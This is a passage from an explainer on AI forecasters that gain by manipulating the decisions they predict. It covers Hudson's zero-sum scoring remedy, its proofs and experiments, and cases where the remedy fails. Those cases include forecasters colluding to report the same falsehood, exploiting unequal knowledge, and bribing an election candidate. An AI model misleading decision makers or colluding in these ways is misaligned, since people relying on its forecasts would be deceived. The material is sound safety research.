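The forecaster in the example lies because its expected loss includes the entropy of the outcome as well as its own inaccuracy. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring it on an estimate of the inaccuracy alone. Suppose the forecaster gives an event probability f after some action, people take that action in n similar cases, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them. For the quadratic score, the estimate is:

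estimated divergence = (p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ (n − 1)

The first term is too large on average because p̂ varies by chance, and the second term corrects for this. Every accurate forecast then has an expected penalty of zero, no matter how uncertain the outcome is.

This also works for ordinary forecasts, as long as an accurate one exists. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero, while the alarmist forecast of 100% would have a positive one. But the method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a forecast about a single event. It also leaves a forecaster indifferent between honesty and the lie Othman and Sandholm describe, since both have an expected penalty of zero. It removes the reward for misleading the decision maker but doesn't ensure that the decision maker takes the better action.

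### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy removes the entropy using a single outcome. Two forecasters each give a forecast for every action. After the decision maker acts, each receives its own score minus its rival's:

first forecaster's score = S(first forecast, outcome) − S(second forecast, outcome)

With more than two forecasters, each is compared with the average of the others. The scores always add up to zero.

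The split of log loss into entropy and divergence shows why this helps. Let H be the entropy of the outcome and D₁ and D₂ the two forecasts' divergences from the truth. The first forecaster's expected score is then:

(−H − D₁) − (−H − D₂) = D₂ − D₁

An action with a more predictable result improves both forecasters' raw scores equally, so the result's entropy cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Neither forecaster therefore gains by making the world easier or harder to predict.

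The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, and then takes the action that looks best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, with both forecasters honest about action 2, the results are:

| First forecast for action 1 | Second forecast for action 1 | Action taken | First score | Second score |
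|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only one of the two forecasters lies, it loses 0.22. If both lie, the worse action is taken, but either could gain 0.22 by reporting truthfully instead.

#### Why the best action wins

The general proof concerns equilibria, situations in which no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

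An honest forecaster has a divergence of zero, so its expected score can't be negative, whatever the action. Since every forecaster could be honest and the scores add up to zero, each one's expected score must be zero in equilibrium.

Suppose a forecaster exaggerates the merits of an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an exaggerated action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the decision maker goes by the more favourable forecast. The honest forecaster would then expect a positive score, which is impossible in equilibrium. Now suppose a forecaster understates the merits of the best action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it, and the decision maker would choose it, so the honest forecaster would again expect a positive score. So in every equilibrium the decision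 maker takes the best action, and all the forecasters are honest about it.

The forecasters need not be honest about the other actions, but their forecasts can only be so far off. In the example, action 2 has a 25% chance of success, but the forecasts for it could settle anywhere between about 8% and 50%. If one forecaster went below 8%, its rival could forecast slightly more than 50%. The decision maker would then take action 2, and the rival's forecast would score better than the one that was too low.

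#### Other ways to decide

Ignoring the less favourable forecast may be hard to accept in practice. Hudson proves that with two forecasters, a decision maker who maximises expected utility can average their forecasts instead. Under another rule, the decision maker always takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This rule makes complete honesty the only equilibrium, but slight errors in the forecasts would make the decision maker's actions more or less arbitrary.

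A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among those that are acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require taking terrible actions. The intensive care unit could choose at random between two promising treatments without withholding care.

Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring can do this. Any symmetric rule that leads to the best action for every possible set of preferences, and strictly rewards honesty about whichever action is taken, must score each forecaster relative to the others, though the designer may add an amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. For example, ranking forecasters on a common leaderboard is not enough if they answered different questions, because the entropies then don't cancel.

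### Searching many actions

Conditional forecasts remove a forecast's influence only if the actions are described in enough detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The forecast can still influence what the diner orders. For example, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order a cheap dish. Asking about every dish at every restaurant would solve this, but the list could be enormous.

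The decision maker can instead split the actions in half and ask the forecasters what would happen if the search continued in each half. The decision maker then chooses the better half and splits it again. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions. The forecasters have to work out which action the later rounds will lead to, and Hudson proves that they still have an incentive to be honest.

In a shortcut that needs only one comparison, a forecaster first predicts which action the decision maker will finally take, and the competing forecasters then compare that action with all the others. Both results assume that forecasters can reason perfectly about the remaining search, and this assumption is especially demanding for the shortcut.

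### The experiment

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked better. Hudson trained the forecasters on log loss and included the forecasts' effect on the decision in the gradient, so that training rewarded influence directly.

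Forecasters trained without any remedy were the most accurate on the actions that were taken. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving at about the same time. Once the forecast for an action was inaccurate, training pushed the forecaster to keep that action from being chosen and discouraged corrections that would have made it more likely to be chosen.

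Hudson compared this with two versions of zero-sum training. In one, the forecaster competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the same network produced two slightly different forecasts because random parts of it were switched off each time. In both versions, the decision maker's utility and the accuracy of forecasts for all actions kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts, or allowed only actions with above-median expected utility.

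A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Hudson tried both zero-sum versions and a stop-gradient, which removes the part of the gradient that runs through the decision. All three reduced the manipulation. The version with two different forecasts worked faster than the stop-gradient and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage over the version with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

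The identical copy and the stop-gradient gave almost the same results because the part of the gradient that rewards influence is zero against an identical copy. That part multiplies each change in an action's probability by the forecaster's lead over its rival on that action, and a forecaster has no lead over an identical copy. When the forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate forecaster gains from having its action chosen. Hudson suggests that this helps training get unstuck, because it brings badly forecast actions back into use.

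This limits what we can learn from the experiment. For a network trained by gradient descent, a stop-gradient could provide most of the benefit of zero-sum scoring. Zero-sum scoring should matter more for a system that searches for the forecast with the best expected score, because a stop-gradient does not restrain that search. Hudson did not test such a system. The simulated decision maker also chose partly at random, whereas the main theorem is about one who always takes the best-looking action. A longer account of the work, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, treats the theorems as the main result, on the grounds that experiments with current models provide only limited evidence about more agent-like ones.

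No larger test seems to have followed. In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues cited zero-sum competition as a notable solution, but their experiments used synthetic data to examine the divergence estimates.

### Where the cancellation fails

#### Unequal knowledge

The entropy cancels only if both forecasters know the same things, because otherwise they don't benefit equally from an easier outcome. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and gives every action a 50% chance of success. Its loss is then the same whatever happens, so subtracting it removes none of the first forecaster's incentive. If the decision maker averages the forecasts, the first forecaster can report 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. The averages are 35% and 37.5%, so the decision maker takes the worse action. The first forecaster then beats its rival by 0.13, whereas honest forecasts would have given it no advantage.

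Decision markets have a similar weakness, even though their traders compete. In the version the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each action, and forecasts for actions not taken don't count. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. The last trader knows that wind's figure is right but that solar's chance is really one third. If the trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the trader is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

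One way to equalise knowledge is to use two copies of the same model. But each copy must then treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though both will give the same answer. A copy that expected the other to match whatever it reported would expect to score zero with any answer, so it would have no reason to be honest. *Safe predictive agents* describes it as an open problem to ensure that each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed.

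Forecasters with private information are even harder to handle. The choice of an action reveals something about what the others reported, so each forecaster has an incentive to predict the result given that the action was chosen, which can differ from its honest view beforehand. *Safe predictive agents* expresses doubt, after long work on this case, that any scoring rule can guarantee honest first reports. Repeated public forecasts might lead the forecasters to a shared view, but an early lie could benefit a forecaster if it misled a rival into a bigger mistake later.

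#### Collusion and selection

Two forecasters that care only about their scores have nothing to gain by colluding, because the scores always sum to zero. If they share some other goal, however, they could agree to report the same falsehood, accept scores of zero, and get the action they both wanted. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each forecaster pursues its own score.

Developers could also undo the remedy. Every pair of competing forecasters has an average score of zero, so the scores don't show which pair is better. A company that instead compared pairs by their raw log loss in use would be running an outer loop that again favoured forecasters that had made their users more predictable.

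#### Influence that remains

Competition removes part of the problem even when the actions are too vague or aren't specified at all. *Safe predictive agents* considers a forecaster that publishes its forecast first and a rival that sees it and answers in secret. If the first forecaster announces that a bank run is certain, the true chance becomes 94.6%. The rival reports 94.6% and wins by about 0.006 on the quadratic score used earlier. The first forecaster does better to announce a fixed point, where the rival can't beat it, but it gains nothing by choosing 10% over 90%. Competition therefore removes the gain from exaggerating and from making the outcome more predictable, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from announcing 90% and making a run likely.

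Forecasters that can also affect the world in other ways would have a new incentive to change the outcome. A commenter on the post gives the example of an election that everyone expects Bob to win. One forecaster could bribe Bob to drop out and then bet on Alice. The entropy still cancels, but the forecaster gains because its rivals are now wrong. Zero-sum scoring is therefore suited only to systems that can't affect the world except through their forecasts.

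It is also unclear how to use the method when training large models. Pretraining on fixed text involves no decisions, so the competing scores have nothing to cancel. The post suggests adding artificial exercises in which a model's forecasts influence simple AI decision makers. A model might learn to avoid manipulation only in these exercises, though the author thinks that would be somewhat unnatural.
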